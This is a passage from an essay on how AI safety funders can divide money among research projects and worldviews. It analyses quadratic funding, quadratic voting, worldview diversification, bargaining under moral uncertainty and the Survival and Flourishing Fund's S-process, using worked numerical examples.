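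This proof assumes that contributors know their own benefit, care only about that, act independently, ignore the cost of the match and know what others will give. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study by Freitas and Maldonado (2022) that drops the last assumption. When people know only their own preferences, the scheme usually misses the best level of funding. Wrong guesses about what others will give can matter a lot, because the effect of each contribution depends on the others. If 1,000 people each give $1, the project receives $1 million, and one of them could add more than $800 by giving $2 instead.

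### When the matching fund is too small

The match grows quickly. With ten equal contributors, it makes up 90% of the project's money. Buterin and colleagues therefore suggest a version for sponsors with a fixed budget:

F = α(Σ√c)² + (1 − α)Σc

Each project keeps its contributions and gets a fraction α of the full match. A project with many contributors then stops growing when another dollar would still do about 1/α dollars of good, or $10 if α is 0.1. Such projects are all underfunded to about the same degree, so the sponsor couldn't do much better by moving money between them. This approximation is inaccurate for projects with only a few contributors.

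The sponsor can't know the right α in advance, because it depends on what people will give. Sponsors usually calculate the full matches after a round closes, then scale them all down to fit the budget. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* points out that nobody has proved this version efficient. Scaling the matches down also makes projects compete for the same pool. If the sponsor had only $3 for matching, Evaluations would get all of it and end up with $6, but any match for Theory would come out of that $3.

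### Three Bens

Suppose Ben divides his $3 equally among three false identities. Under the full formula, Theory now receives $9, as much as Evaluations, although Ben is its only supporter. If the matching fund has only $3, Theory gets half of it and Evaluations drops from $6 to $4.50. Under the full formula, a sole supporter who splits a contribution equally among n identities multiplies the project's funding by n, so Ben could turn $3 into $60 with twenty false identities.

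A smaller match makes fraud less profitable but doesn't stop it. Buterin and colleagues consider someone who poses as 20 people and gives x dollars to their own cause as each one, with α set to 0.1. They calculate that this person pays 20x and gets back 40x, and that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten identities. But they leave out the (1 − α) part of their formula, which returns another 18x. With it included, even two identities are enough to make a profit, though only 10%.

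Real people can do the same thing by trading support. If Ana gives $2 to Interpretability and Ben gives $2 to Theory, each project receives $2. If they each give $1 to both, each project receives $4, though neither has changed their mind. Buterin and colleagues argue that large cartels tend to fall apart. In their example, 100 people each put in $1,000 and share the proceeds, and a member who secretly pays nothing ends up about $800 better off than one who pays. That temptation is probably weaker among the few dozen AI safety grantmakers, who will have to deal with one another for years. An expert panel can easily prevent false identities by inviting people by name, but friends on the panel could still trade support.

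### Counting the same benefit three times

The proof adds up benefits because they go to different people. If the software tool saves one group $500 and another $300, it saves them $800 in total. Alignment experts, however, are mostly estimating a project's benefit to everyone. If Ana, Ben and Cho all think that another dollar for Evaluations would do 50 cents of good for the world, they are describing the same 50 cents, so the project isn't worth another dollar. But quadratic funding adds their estimates to get $1.50. It would keep paying until the estimates summed to $1, an average of 33 cents each, and would waste even more with a larger panel.

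*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that the formula overspends whenever contributors care about one another's benefits. This is a notable concession because Weyl helped invent quadratic funding. For example, if each of the three research groups valued the others' benefits as much as its own, each would give $36,000, and the tool would receive $324,000 to produce benefits worth $216,000.

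A funder could correct for the repetition by dividing F by the number of experts on the panel. Each expert would then give until the average estimate, instead of the sum, reached $1. But Evaluations would receive $9/3 = $3, which is what the evaluators put in, and Theory would receive only $1 of Ben's $3. No set of contributions produces a match under this formula. The match was meant to make up for selfishness, so people who already count everyone's benefit don't need it.

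*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* raises a related objection. If n experts agree on a project, the funder has some reason to give it more, but no reason to give it n² times as much. Experts can also agree without having researched the question independently. On the earlier panel of ten, five people repeat the view of a sixth and four work independently. If the six each give $1 to one project and the four each give $1 to another, the first project receives $36, although its support rests on one person's research, and the second receives $16.

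An expert's contribution may reflect their belief about the project, but also their income, generosity, guess at what others will give, and personal interest in the outcome. Ben might give $3 instead of $30 because he doubts the project or because he has rent to pay.

The basic formula also gives critics no way to object to a dangerous project. Buterin and colleagues describe a variant in which people can pay to reduce a project's funding. If Ana and Ben each give $1 and Cho pays $1 against, the project receives (1 + 1 − 1)² = $1 instead of $4. This variant would give some weight to an expert who fears that research will speed up dangerous capabilities, but an expert who merely dislikes interpretability could use it too.

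### Does giving everyone equal credits help?

A funder could remove differences in income by giving each expert the same number of credits to spend on projects. But this also removes the option of keeping the money, which the proof depends on. People spending their own money stop when a project is no longer worth it to them, while experts have no reason to leave credits unspent. An expert who considers all four projects nearly worthless will therefore spend as much as one who considers them all vital, and the funder will learn only which projects each expert prefers.

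*Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* introduced a funding round that gave people money to donate. A LessWrong commenter on the post doubted, for similar reasons, that the scheme was "theoretically optimal". In the commenter's example, two donors would do best overall if both backed their shared second choice, but each is tempted to back their own favorite instead.

Matching can remove that temptation, but only if the experts expect one another to cooperate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each have $1 to direct, and their scores show how much they value each dollar a project receives. If Ana expects the other two to back Evaluations, her dollar raises its funding from $4 to $9, which is worth 5 × 6 = 30 points to her, compared with 9 points at Interpretability. If she expects nobody else to back Evaluations, her dollar is worth only 6 points there, so she prefers Interpretability. Ben and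 Cho are in the same position, so Evaluations could end up with $9 or nothing even if the experts' opinions of it stay the same.

Equal credits also leave the double counting in place, since three experts with the same opinion still produce three contributions and a match.

### Quadratic voting at LessWrong

Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of points and, unlike quadratic funding, doesn't bring in extra money. Casting v votes for an option takes v² points, so the first vote takes 1 point and the tenth takes 19. Because each further vote takes more points, a sincere voter will cast votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about each option. If every vote took the same number of points, they would spend them all on one favorite.

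If Ana, Ben and Cho had 100 points each and voted in proportion to their scores, Evaluations would get about 16 votes, Interpretability 13, Oversight 11 and Theory 10. Voting this way is much like averaging the scores after correcting for how generously each evaluator scores, which a funder can do without a points system. The advantage of points is that evaluators have to make trade-offs and can't give everything a 10.

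LessWrong adopted the method for its first annual review, in which users judged the best posts of 2018. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part, each with 500 points to distribute among 75 posts. The typical post got 17 votes. Two or three people casting moderately strong votes could change a post's total by 10 to 15, which moved it about ten places. The organizers trusted the very top of the list more than the middle. That may be right, although the two NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers.

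The votes did show how divided readers were. Every post had at least five votes in favor, and all but one had at least one against. One voter used 465 of 500 points to give a single post −30. An average would have hidden that vote. A funder who saw such a vote on a grant should first ask the voter about it.

Voters also found ways to stretch their points. If casting n votes for a post uses n² points, giving five posts 10 votes each uses all 500 points. Giving those five 9 votes each and 45 other posts −1 each has the same effect on the ranking but uses only 450. One commenter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote, partly for this reason. Voters can also trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two voters with different favorites can each multiply their voting power by √2 this way, even if the organizers have checked everyone's identity.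 With 100 points each, they can each give their own favorite 10 votes. If both instead split their points evenly between the two favorites, each favorite gets about 14 votes.

LessWrong still holds the review. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters and 671 nominated posts. The site no longer treats voters as equals. It now multiplies each person's votes by their "Strong Vote power", which grows with their standing on the site. The winners get a place on a list of the year's best posts, whereas grant applicants would have salaries at stake and so much more reason to look for trades.

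### A popularity contest at Gitcoin

Most experience with quadratic funding comes from Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software and other public goods. It had distributed more than $50 million this way by the time *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* appeared. In a typical round, organizers vet the projects, set aside $50,000 to $200,000 for matching and let anyone donate. To make false identities harder to create, Gitcoin asks users to link social media accounts and put up some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can receive.

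Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds, and six complained that the formula favored the most popular projects. Donors had no time to read every proposal, so they gave to names they knew, and projects with good marketing could beat those with good engineers. One manager replied that projects that fail to deliver lose their supporters after a round or two. That may be true of software, which users can try, but donors can't tell so quickly whether an alignment project has reduced any risk. The managers had also noticed coordinated giving, though the interviews don't establish how much money it redirected.

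Miller and colleagues designed a new formula to weaken such blocs. In the original formula, every pair of donors adds to the match. The new one uses pairs of groups, and a match depends on support from people who belong to one group but not the other. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated the donors to each project as a group. As a result, people who give to all the same projects add little to the match on one another's donations. From late 2023, round managers used the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 rounds, which gave out about $4 million.

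All eight managers thought the new formula divided money better, though half worried that smaller matches would attract fewer donors. Their approval is encouraging but limited evidence, because the interviewers had designed the formula and nobody compared what the funded projects achieved.

One manager pointed out that if several people follow the projects closely and independently conclude that the same ones are good, the new formula penalizes them for agreeing. This flaw would matter a great deal on an expert panel, where two experts with identical lists may have copied each other or may both be right, and a record of donations can't show which. The formula would still be useful in alignment. Five theorists who backed only theory projects would attract little matching money, while a project with support from both theorists and interpretability researchers would do well. But that makes it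 even harder for Ben to get money for an idea that only theorists can appreciate.

Crypto organizations still run rounds with the formula. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) describes one with 103 eligible projects and a matching pool of $80,000, almost three times the $28,890 that 744 people donated. No project could take more than 7% of the pool. A cap that low limits both the damage from a popularity contest and the reward for an exceptional project.

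### EA Community Choice

The test of quadratic funding closest to AI safety was a round that Manifund held in August and September 2024 for projects serving the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. According to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, participants were each offered $100 to $800 to give away, depending on their involvement in the community. An anonymous donor provided $100,000 for these donations and another $100,000 for the match. The round had 340 participants, according to Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page.

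Manifund advised people to give according to how much value they had personally gotten from a project. That is much closer to what the theorem requires than a forecast of how research will affect the world. But participants couldn't keep the money, and they could give it to projects they worked on themselves.

Manifund's payment records show that four of 54 projects received $63,745, almost two-thirds of the matching funds, while half received less than $500 each. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, got the most, at $24,628. Act I, which studies how several AI systems and people behave together, got $14,830, and MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, got $1,501. The formula magnifies differences in the number of backers, and some people may have thought that MATS had enough money already, so these sums don't mean that participants considered Act I ten times as valuable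 as MATS.

*Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* is a participant's account of how they and their partner divided $600 among projects. They spread the money widely, partly for the match but mostly because they thought a visible sign of support was worth more to a project than an extra $10. They gave the largest amounts to projects that one or both of them thought stood out. As far as they could see, most people gave nothing to their own projects, but a handful gave them all their money. The formula offers some protection against this because a project with only one donor gets no match, but that protection disappears as soon as a few friends also donate.

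Manifund had some warning that quadratic funding might not work well, because Austin Chen had already tried it in June 2022 at Manifold, a prediction market company, to distribute money to charities. In a comment on *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, Chen explained that Manifold dropped it because it seemed to do little to encourage donations and didn't divide the money particularly well.

### Little use in AI safety

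Manifund invited donors to sponsor a similar round for technical AI safety projects when it announced the 2024 round. No AI safety funder appears to have held one in 2025 or 2026. Manifund stayed with regranting in 2025, and Lightcone Commons chose the S-process, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes. Both methods rely on a few people who have time to study the projects, while quadratic funding works best with many people who know what they want for themselves.

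Alignment researchers can judge how much some things are worth to them, such as evaluation software, datasets and shared office space. A funder could match what research groups pay toward these from their own budgets. The groups would be spending money they could use for something else, and the funder could easily check that each group exists. Friendly groups could still agree to support each other's tools, so the funder would need to cap the match and look closely at any tool that nobody seems to use.

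## How can a budget be divided among competing worldviews?

Matching can help research groups pay for tools they all use, but it doesn't settle how much a funder should spend on theory when one expert expects great things from it and another expects nothing. Such disagreements often come from differing worldviews, which are connected sets of empirical, strategic and moral assumptions that lead the people who hold them to rank many projects similarly. A funder can give each plausible worldview a share of the budget, to be spent on the projects that rank highest under it, without deciding which worldview is right. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, calls this worldview diversification and still follows the practice, as its *Worldview Diversification* explains.

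### From choosing causes to choosing research directions

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, made the case for dividing a budget among worldviews in 2016, when the organization was choosing between whole causes. Open Philanthropy relied on an estimate that a leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. It also estimated that campaigns against battery cages could give a hen the equivalent of a year of life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't count at all. Very few assumptions in between make the two causes equal, so a funder who follows a single best guess will spend everything on one of them.

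Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews, which respectively emphasize measurable gains in wellbeing (often for the world's poorest people), preventing global catastrophes, speeding up scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. It divides money among them largely according to how credible it finds each one. It admits that it has no precise formula and won't maximize impact by any single standard. It also thinks that small donors and people with firm convictions can reasonably choose one area. Alignment research belongs mainly to the worldview about catastrophes, so this policy doesn't settle how to divide money between theory and interpretability, and the arguments for it may not apply to that choice.

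Coefficient Giving finds the argument from incommensurability the most compelling. Someone who values animals and people equally and someone who values only people may share no scale for comparing results. Most alignment experts do share one. Ana and Ben both want to lower the chance of disaster, and a percentage point less risk means the same to both. They disagree about which research would achieve it, which is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Incommensurability matters more when evaluators want different outcomes, as members of CaML's panel did when they compared preventing vast suffering with preventing extinction.

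Karnofsky also argued that any of several worldviews might prove best after more thought, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it. Much the same reasoning applies to alignment. Of the twelve specialists who rated the importance of verifiable AI architectures, at least seven gave the highest score and at least three gave a 1 or a 2.

In another argument, Karnofsky imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Suppose ten people each have a favorite cause, and one of them will receive $10 million. For each cause, the first $1 million does 1 unit of good, and $10 million does 2 units. The winner could do 2 units of good by giving everything to their own cause, or 1 unit for each of the ten causes by sharing equally. Without an agreement, each person has a one-in-ten chance of 2 units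 for their cause, or 0.2 on average. With an agreement to share, each is certain of 1 unit, so all ten should sign.

That argument treats each worldview as a person with a fair claim to some of the money. Ben has no such claim on behalf of theory. If theory can't reduce risk, he would want the money to go elsewhere, because he cares about safety, not theory for its own sake.

Spreading money also gives a funder staff and grantees in several areas, so it can expand quickly in whichever turns out best. Daniel Filan's warning that general AI may not grow out of language models is a good reason to keep a few theory groups going, since rebuilding a dissolved group takes time. But this flexibility is less useful if transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may, because a small group would have little time to grow even after its approach started to look promising.

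### How diminishing returns divide the money

Karnofsky's remaining argument was that each worldview offers only a limited number of excellent opportunities. This argument applies at least as well to research directions as to causes, and a short calculation shows how much diversification it supports.

Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's worldview is right, a 30% chance that Ben's is and a 20% chance that Cho's is. To keep the example simple, only the right person's favorite direction (Interpretability, Theory or Oversight) would do any good. If every million spent on the right direction does 1 unit of good, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the millions spent on each, the expected value is

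0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃

Moving $1 million from Theory to Interpretability gains an expected 0.5 units of good and loses 0.3, so with constant returns everything should go to Interpretability. That gives an expected 5 units, compared with 3.8 for a 50/30/20 split. But this choice is fragile, because it can depend on estimating the value of alignment theory more precisely than anyone can. If $1 million spent on Theory would do 1.6 units of good when Ben is right, its expected value is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, which is less than 0.5, so Theory still gets nothing. At 1.7 units the expected value is 0.51, and Theory gets all $10 million.

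Now suppose that x million spent on the right direction does ln(x) units of good, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the money then adds the same amount of good. The funder wants to maximize

Σp·ln(x) = 0.5 ln(x₁) + 0.3 ln(x₂) + 0.2 ln(x₃)

The expected marginal value of each direction is p/x, the slope of its term. At the best division these slopes are equal, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving money to where the slope is steeper. Each x is therefore proportional to its p, so the budget divides 50/30/20, with $5 million for Interpretability, $3 million for Theory and $2 million for Oversight. Another million in any of them would add about 0.1 units.

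This funder is not averse to risk and cares only about the expected amount of good. It spreads the money because the tenth million would do less good in Interpretability than in Theory or Oversight.

The division changes with the funder's assumptions, as the table shows in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Interpretability | Theory | Oversight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant returns | 10 | 0 | 0 |
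| Constant returns, Theory worth twice as much if right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Logarithmic returns | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Logarithmic returns, Theory worth twice as much if right | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Logarithmic returns, other funders already giving 8, 1 and 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Credences alone determine the shares only if each direction would be equally valuable if its supporters were right. Logarithmic returns are also assumed for convenience rather than measured, and they guarantee some money to any direction with a credence above zero. Karnofsky roughly guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would do about twice the good, which favors the leading direction slightly more than logarithmic returns do.

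The last row matters most in a field with one dominant funder. The three directions will receive $20 million, including what others give, so the best totals are $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. A funder who believes most strongly in Interpretability should give it the least, because others have already funded most of its best total.

Diminishing returns are a reason to divide a budget among worldviews, but not to divide it equally. Karnofsky considered ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does twice the good, putting everything into the best worldview yields 10 units of good, and dividing the money equally yields 14. The best division gives 53% to the leading worldview and yields 15.7. If the leader were more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it everything would do more good than dividing the money equally.

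### Are separate budgets necessary?

Some critics argue that a funder doesn't need a separate budget for each worldview, because someone who estimates how quickly returns diminish in each research direction and maximizes expected value will already diversify by the right amount. This is a strong objection for alignment, where most evaluators share a goal. Diminishing returns also explain why the size of a donation matters. A person giving $50,000 barely changes the marginal value of any direction, so they should usually back the single best project. The $160 million for Resolution, however, probably reduced the value of the next dollar for theory considerably.

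Maximizing expected value makes the budget very sensitive to claims about how much each approach would be worth if it worked. Suppose Ben says that theory would be worth 100 times as much as either alternative. With logarithmic returns, theory's weight becomes 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the others, and it gets 98% of the money. A fixed share limits the damage if Ben is exaggerating, but also the benefit if he is right. The funder has to decide whether trusting him too much or too little is the more likely mistake, and claims of hundredfold differences in an untested field deserve some suspicion.

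One simulation compared three rules for dividing money between two causes of uncertain value, assuming constant returns. The Bayesian rule gives everything to the cause with the higher expected value. The minimax rule minimizes the worst possible loss from backing the wrong cause. If neither cause can do harm, this means dividing the money in proportion to the most each cause could be worth. The proportional rule divides the money in proportion to each cause's expected value. Over 1,000 rounds, the simulation measured how close each rule came to the best division for a risk-averse funder.

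The Bayesian rule came closest most often, followed by minimax and then the proportional rule. But when the Bayesian rule was wrong, it missed by a lot, so it had the largest average squared error. The proportional rule had the smallest, and minimax was in between.

These results only weakly support dividing money among worldviews, because the simulation assumed the risk aversion that defenders of expected value reject. With much less risk aversion, the Bayesian rule had a smaller squared error than the others. Risk aversion is also hard to defend in charity. For example, a sufficiently risk-averse donor would rather be certain of helping one of two people, chosen by a coin toss, than have a 60% chance of helping both, even though the coin toss gives each person only a 50% chance of being helped.

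The minimax rule also rewards exaggeration. If Theory could be worth up to 9 units per dollar and Evaluations up to 3, the rule gives Theory 75% of the money. If Ben persuades the funder that Theory could be worth up to 27, its share rises to 90%, even if the chance of such a result is tiny. The simulation used the 95th percentile as the upper limit, and the rule performed quite differently when the limit was the 80th.

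### Letting worldviews trade

Fixed shares can leave every worldview worse off than it needs to be. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* considers a funder who gives each area the same amount every year. Suppose Theory and Evaluations each get $5 million a year. In the first year Theory has few good applicants, so its last million does 1 unit of good by its own standards, while another million for Evaluations would fund a project that does 4 units by its own. In the second year the situation is reversed. If Theory lent Evaluations $1 million in the first year and got it back in the second, each would gain 3 units.

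Sempere acknowledges that trading would fix this but considers it a patch on a deeper problem, since the terms would depend on arbitrary things such as who negotiates better. Sempere would prefer the funder to estimate the relative value of results in different areas and move money until the last dollar does equal good in each. That is a reasonable aim for alignment directions that share a goal. When a funder can't make such estimates, loans still provide much of the benefit. The funder would have to enforce repayment, even if it had lost confidence in the lender's worldview by then. The lender might also want interest, since Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar for AI safety is worth more now than in two years.

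Philosophers have developed more general ways for worldviews to trade, mostly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Because even a small group of delegates might win, larger groups have a reason to offer it a compromise.

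Suppose a funder can make only one grant and gives Ana's worldview 50 delegates, Ben's 30 and Cho's 20. If all the delegates vote for their favorites and a lottery weighted by votes picks the grant, Ana's delegates can expect 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 points on Ana's scale. Ben's can expect 4.9 and Cho's 3.4 on their own scales. All three evaluators gave Evaluations a 6, so every party would do better by agreeing to fund it. Newberry and Ord suggest letting the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then funding the option with the most votes. This avoids the risk that chance picks an option almost nobody wants.

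The compromise depends on what the scores mean. If each extra point doubles a project's value, Evaluations is worth 64 to everyone, but the lottery is worth about 257 to Ana's delegates and 312 to Ben's, so both parties would refuse the deal. Unlike a majority vote, a negotiation allows Ben to hold out for Theory if he thinks it is far better than anything else.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a marketplace instead of a parliament. Each worldview gets a share of the money equal to its credence, and shares are traded only when the expected result is better according to every worldview involved. If no such trade exists, the budget stays at 50/30/20. They illustrate the value of trade with a donor torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. Giving half the money to fertility treatment and half to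 contraception achieves nothing on balance, so spending all of it on malaria nets is better according to both theories.

Something similar could happen in alignment. Suppose people with one worldview want to make open models easier to modify, and people with another want to make them harder to modify. A dollar for either project is worth 10 units to the side that supports it and −10 to the other side, while a dollar for evaluations is worth 3 to both. If each side spends half the budget on its own project, the projects cancel out and both sides end up at 0. If they spend the whole budget on evaluations instead, both get 3 units per dollar.

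Several deals may be better for everyone than no deal. To choose one, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version that gives more weight to worldviews with higher credence. It is equivalent to maximizing

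Σp·ln(gain)

This resembles the earlier calculation, but the logarithm now applies to each worldview's gain rather than to what the money achieves. The formula therefore divides the budget even when returns are constant, because the logarithm builds in aversion to risk about which worldview is right. If each worldview's gain is proportional to the money it receives, and each would get nothing without a deal, the split is again 50/30/20. Multiplying all of Ben's values by 100 doesn't change the split, so he can't get a larger share by claiming that everything he cares about is enormously important.

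Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, with constant returns, their formula rates splitting the money 50/50 and tossing a coin for all of it equally. They doubt that most people who want to split their donations would be as happy with the coin toss. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one way of maximizing expected value. When the disagreement is about facts, the funder has a further reason to prefer expected value. Bargaining protects Ben's share because he favors theory, but the funder should care only about how likely he is to be right.

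The results also depend on how many decisions each negotiation covers. Suppose Ana cares greatly about one grant and slightly about another, and Ben's priorities are the reverse. Each gains 9.5 points from getting their way on the grant they care more about and 0.5 on the other, and loses the same amount if the other person wins. If a coin toss settles each grant, both average 0. If they negotiate the two grants together, each can give way on the one they care less about and gain 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. A funder should therefore have each negotiation cover a whole funding round, or even a year's budget, instead of a single grant. Covering every future grant would be better still in theory, but nobody could work out the terms.

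People whose worldviews lead to different predictions can also bet with their shares of the budget. Suppose Ben gives a theory team a 70% chance of meeting a specified goal by 2028 and Ana gives it 20%. They agree that $1 million will move from Ana's share to Ben's if the team succeeds and from Ben's to Ana's if it fails. Ben expects to gain $400,000 and Ana $600,000, so both should accept. The bet also directs money to theory when it is most useful there, since further theory research is more valuable if the first results are good. Alignment suits such bets better than moral philosophy does, because Ana and Ben disagree about what will happen and not only about what matters. But they need a goal that both consider informative, and success at a narrow mathematical task might not convince Ana that theory will ever make real systems safer.

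### Who draws the worldviews and sets their weights?

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy defined its worldviews badly. He saw little real uncertainty about whether only humans matter, or only people alive today, yet the organization's categories seemed to depend on those questions. He would instead separate reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and taking long shots with enormous potential benefits. The main uncertainty would then be how far to trust speculative estimates. Coefficient Giving's current list partly addresses this criticism, because it includes scientific and technological progress and distinguishes worldviews by their evidence and strategies as well as their values.

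Changing the categories can also change who gets the money. One critic argued that Chappell's second category would mean helping the people most able to contribute in the future, often at the expense of those in extreme poverty. That would be very different from existing global health programs.

An alignment funder would do better to define worldviews by the assumptions that divide experts, such as whether there will be time to test each new generation of models. Treating interpretability and theory as worldviews would be the mistake Chappell describes. Two people may support interpretability for opposite reasons, one because it will catch deception in systems like today's and the other because it may reveal how quite different systems will think. If worldviews are defined by assumptions, the budget share for people who expect enough time could go to evaluations and some interpretability,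 and the share for people who expect a sudden jump could go to theory and a different kind of interpretability.

The weights are also a matter of judgment. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down how they would divide the money and discuss their differences, but left the final decision to its funders. It expected at least half of the money to go to improving the long-term future. Worldview diversification still requires someone to combine conflicting opinions into a set of credences.

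A funder could ask the evaluators for those credences and average them, but the choice of panel might determine the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each give their own worldview 80% and the other two 10%. Each worldview then averages one-third. If the funder invites a second theorist who agrees with Ben, Theory's average rises to 45%, although nobody has learned anything new about theory. The funder would do better to choose the weights after hearing the arguments, write down the reasons, and fix the weights before seeing which applicants would benefit.

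If every worldview gets an equal share of the budget, splitting a worldview in two gets it more money. With three worldviews, Theory gets a third of the budget. If its supporters divide into one camp that studies learning and another that wants formal proofs, the two camps together get half. Funding only the worldview with the highest credence instead puts divided worldviews at a disadvantage. Newberry and Ord give the example of someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is chosen because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%.

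Shares based on credence avoid both problems as long as splitting a worldview also splits its credence. If Theory's 30% becomes two camps with 15% each, they still get 30% between them. The formula used by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt has the same property for bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues' version doesn't, because it gives every party equal weight. With Ana, Ben and Cho's original scores and constant returns, this equal-weight version would put the whole budget into Evaluations. If Ana's worldview became two identical parties with 25% each, about 11% would go to Interpretability instead.

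A funder who gives theory 30% credence as a single worldview may give two versions of it 20% each, raising the total to 40%. To prevent this, the funder can first set credences for a few broad worldviews, then divide each worldview's share among its variants.

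## How does the S-process turn separate judgments into grants?

The S-process (the S stands for "simulation") lets each worldview's share of the budget depend on the projects available. With fixed shares, a funder has to set them before knowing what each will buy. In the S-process, evaluators state how much good each additional dollar would do at each project, the funder states how much they value each evaluator's advice, and software simulates the spending. The method guided a $2.01 million round in late 2019, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

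### From curves to grants

An application usually has to convince one person, called a speculator, before the evaluators consider it. Either Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or one of the fund's advisors chooses the speculators, who can award early grants within weeks. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculator's grant. Evaluators can also add an application themselves, but rarely do.

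Each evaluator then draws a marginal value curve for every project they assess. The curve shows what the first dollar is worth, how fast the value falls, and the funding level at which another dollar would be worth nothing. The software simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend. On each turn, an evaluator gives to the project whose next dollar they value most, given what everyone has already contributed. Only the relative sizes of an evaluator's own values matter. If Ben multiplied all of his by 100, his money would go to the same projects, so the funder doesn't need to correct for generous scorers.

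The evaluators repeatedly discuss the simulated grants, revise their curves and rerun the simulation until their last meeting. Meanwhile, the funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct more money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can adjust or ignore the final amounts. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million.

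In 2025 the evaluators considered about 120 proposals. The fund's public list has 88 recommendations, which together with a few unlisted ones came to $34.33 million. Nearly three-quarters of the proposals got funding, so the speculators probably do much of the rejecting, and the S-process mostly decides how much each project gets. The main round of 2026 had about 200 proposals competing for an estimated $14 million to $28 million.

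### Six turns with $3 million

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each have $1 million to direct and take turns allocating it, $0.5 million at a time. Whenever a project receives $0.5 million, all three lower their scores for it by 4.

| Turn | Evaluator | Funds | Next best choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Interpretability (9) | Evaluations (6) |
| 2 | Ben | Theory (10) | Evaluations (6) |
| 3 | Cho | Oversight (8) | Evaluations (6) |
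| 4 | Ana | Evaluations (6) | Interpretability (5) |
| 5 | Ben | Theory (6) | Evaluations (2) |
| 6 | Cho | Oversight (4) | Evaluations (2) |

Theory and Oversight end up with $1 million each, and Interpretability and Evaluations with $0.5 million each. Whoever pays for Evaluations, which everyone likes, has less left for their own favorite. Interpretability gets less than the other two favorites only because Ana was the first for whom Evaluations was the best remaining choice. If Cho moves first in the second round, Cho pays for Evaluations instead, so Interpretability gets $1 million and Oversight $0.5 million.

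Smaller turns make the order unimportant, but the three still don't split the cost of Evaluations evenly. If scores fall smoothly by 8 points per $1 million and each turn is tiny, Theory gets about $970,000, Interpretability $840,000, Oversight $720,000 and Evaluations $470,000. Cho pays about $281,000 of the Evaluations money, Ana $156,000 and Ben only $31,000. Cho pays the most because his favorite, Oversight, starts at 8, lower than the other two favorites, so its score is the first to fall to the level of Evaluations.

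The evaluators had equal budgets in these examples, but the funder's curves can make them unequal. Suppose the funder rates the first $0.5 million that Ana directs at 8, Ben's at 7 and Cho's at 4, and lowers each rating by 2 for every further $0.5 million. The six highest ratings are three of Ana's (8, 6 and 4), two of Ben's (7 and 5) and one of Cho's (4), so Ana directs $1.5 million, Ben $1 million and Cho $0.5 million. If they again take turns directing $0.5 million at a time, Interpretability and Theory get $1 million each, and Oversight and Evaluations get $0.5 million each.

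These ratings can make a large difference. For 2025 the fund expected its main track, with six evaluators, to direct $6 million to $12 million. It expected the smaller freedom and fairness tracks, with three evaluators each, to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The main track ended up recommending $14.97 million, the freedom track $13.99 million and the fairness track $1.8 million. Freedom evaluators therefore averaged about $4.7 million each and fairness evaluators $0.6 million, presumably because Tallinn valued the freedom evaluators' recommendations more. Evaluators on all tracks could fund any project, so the freedom track's $14 million didn't necessarily all go to projects about freedom.

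### Why one excited evaluator is enough

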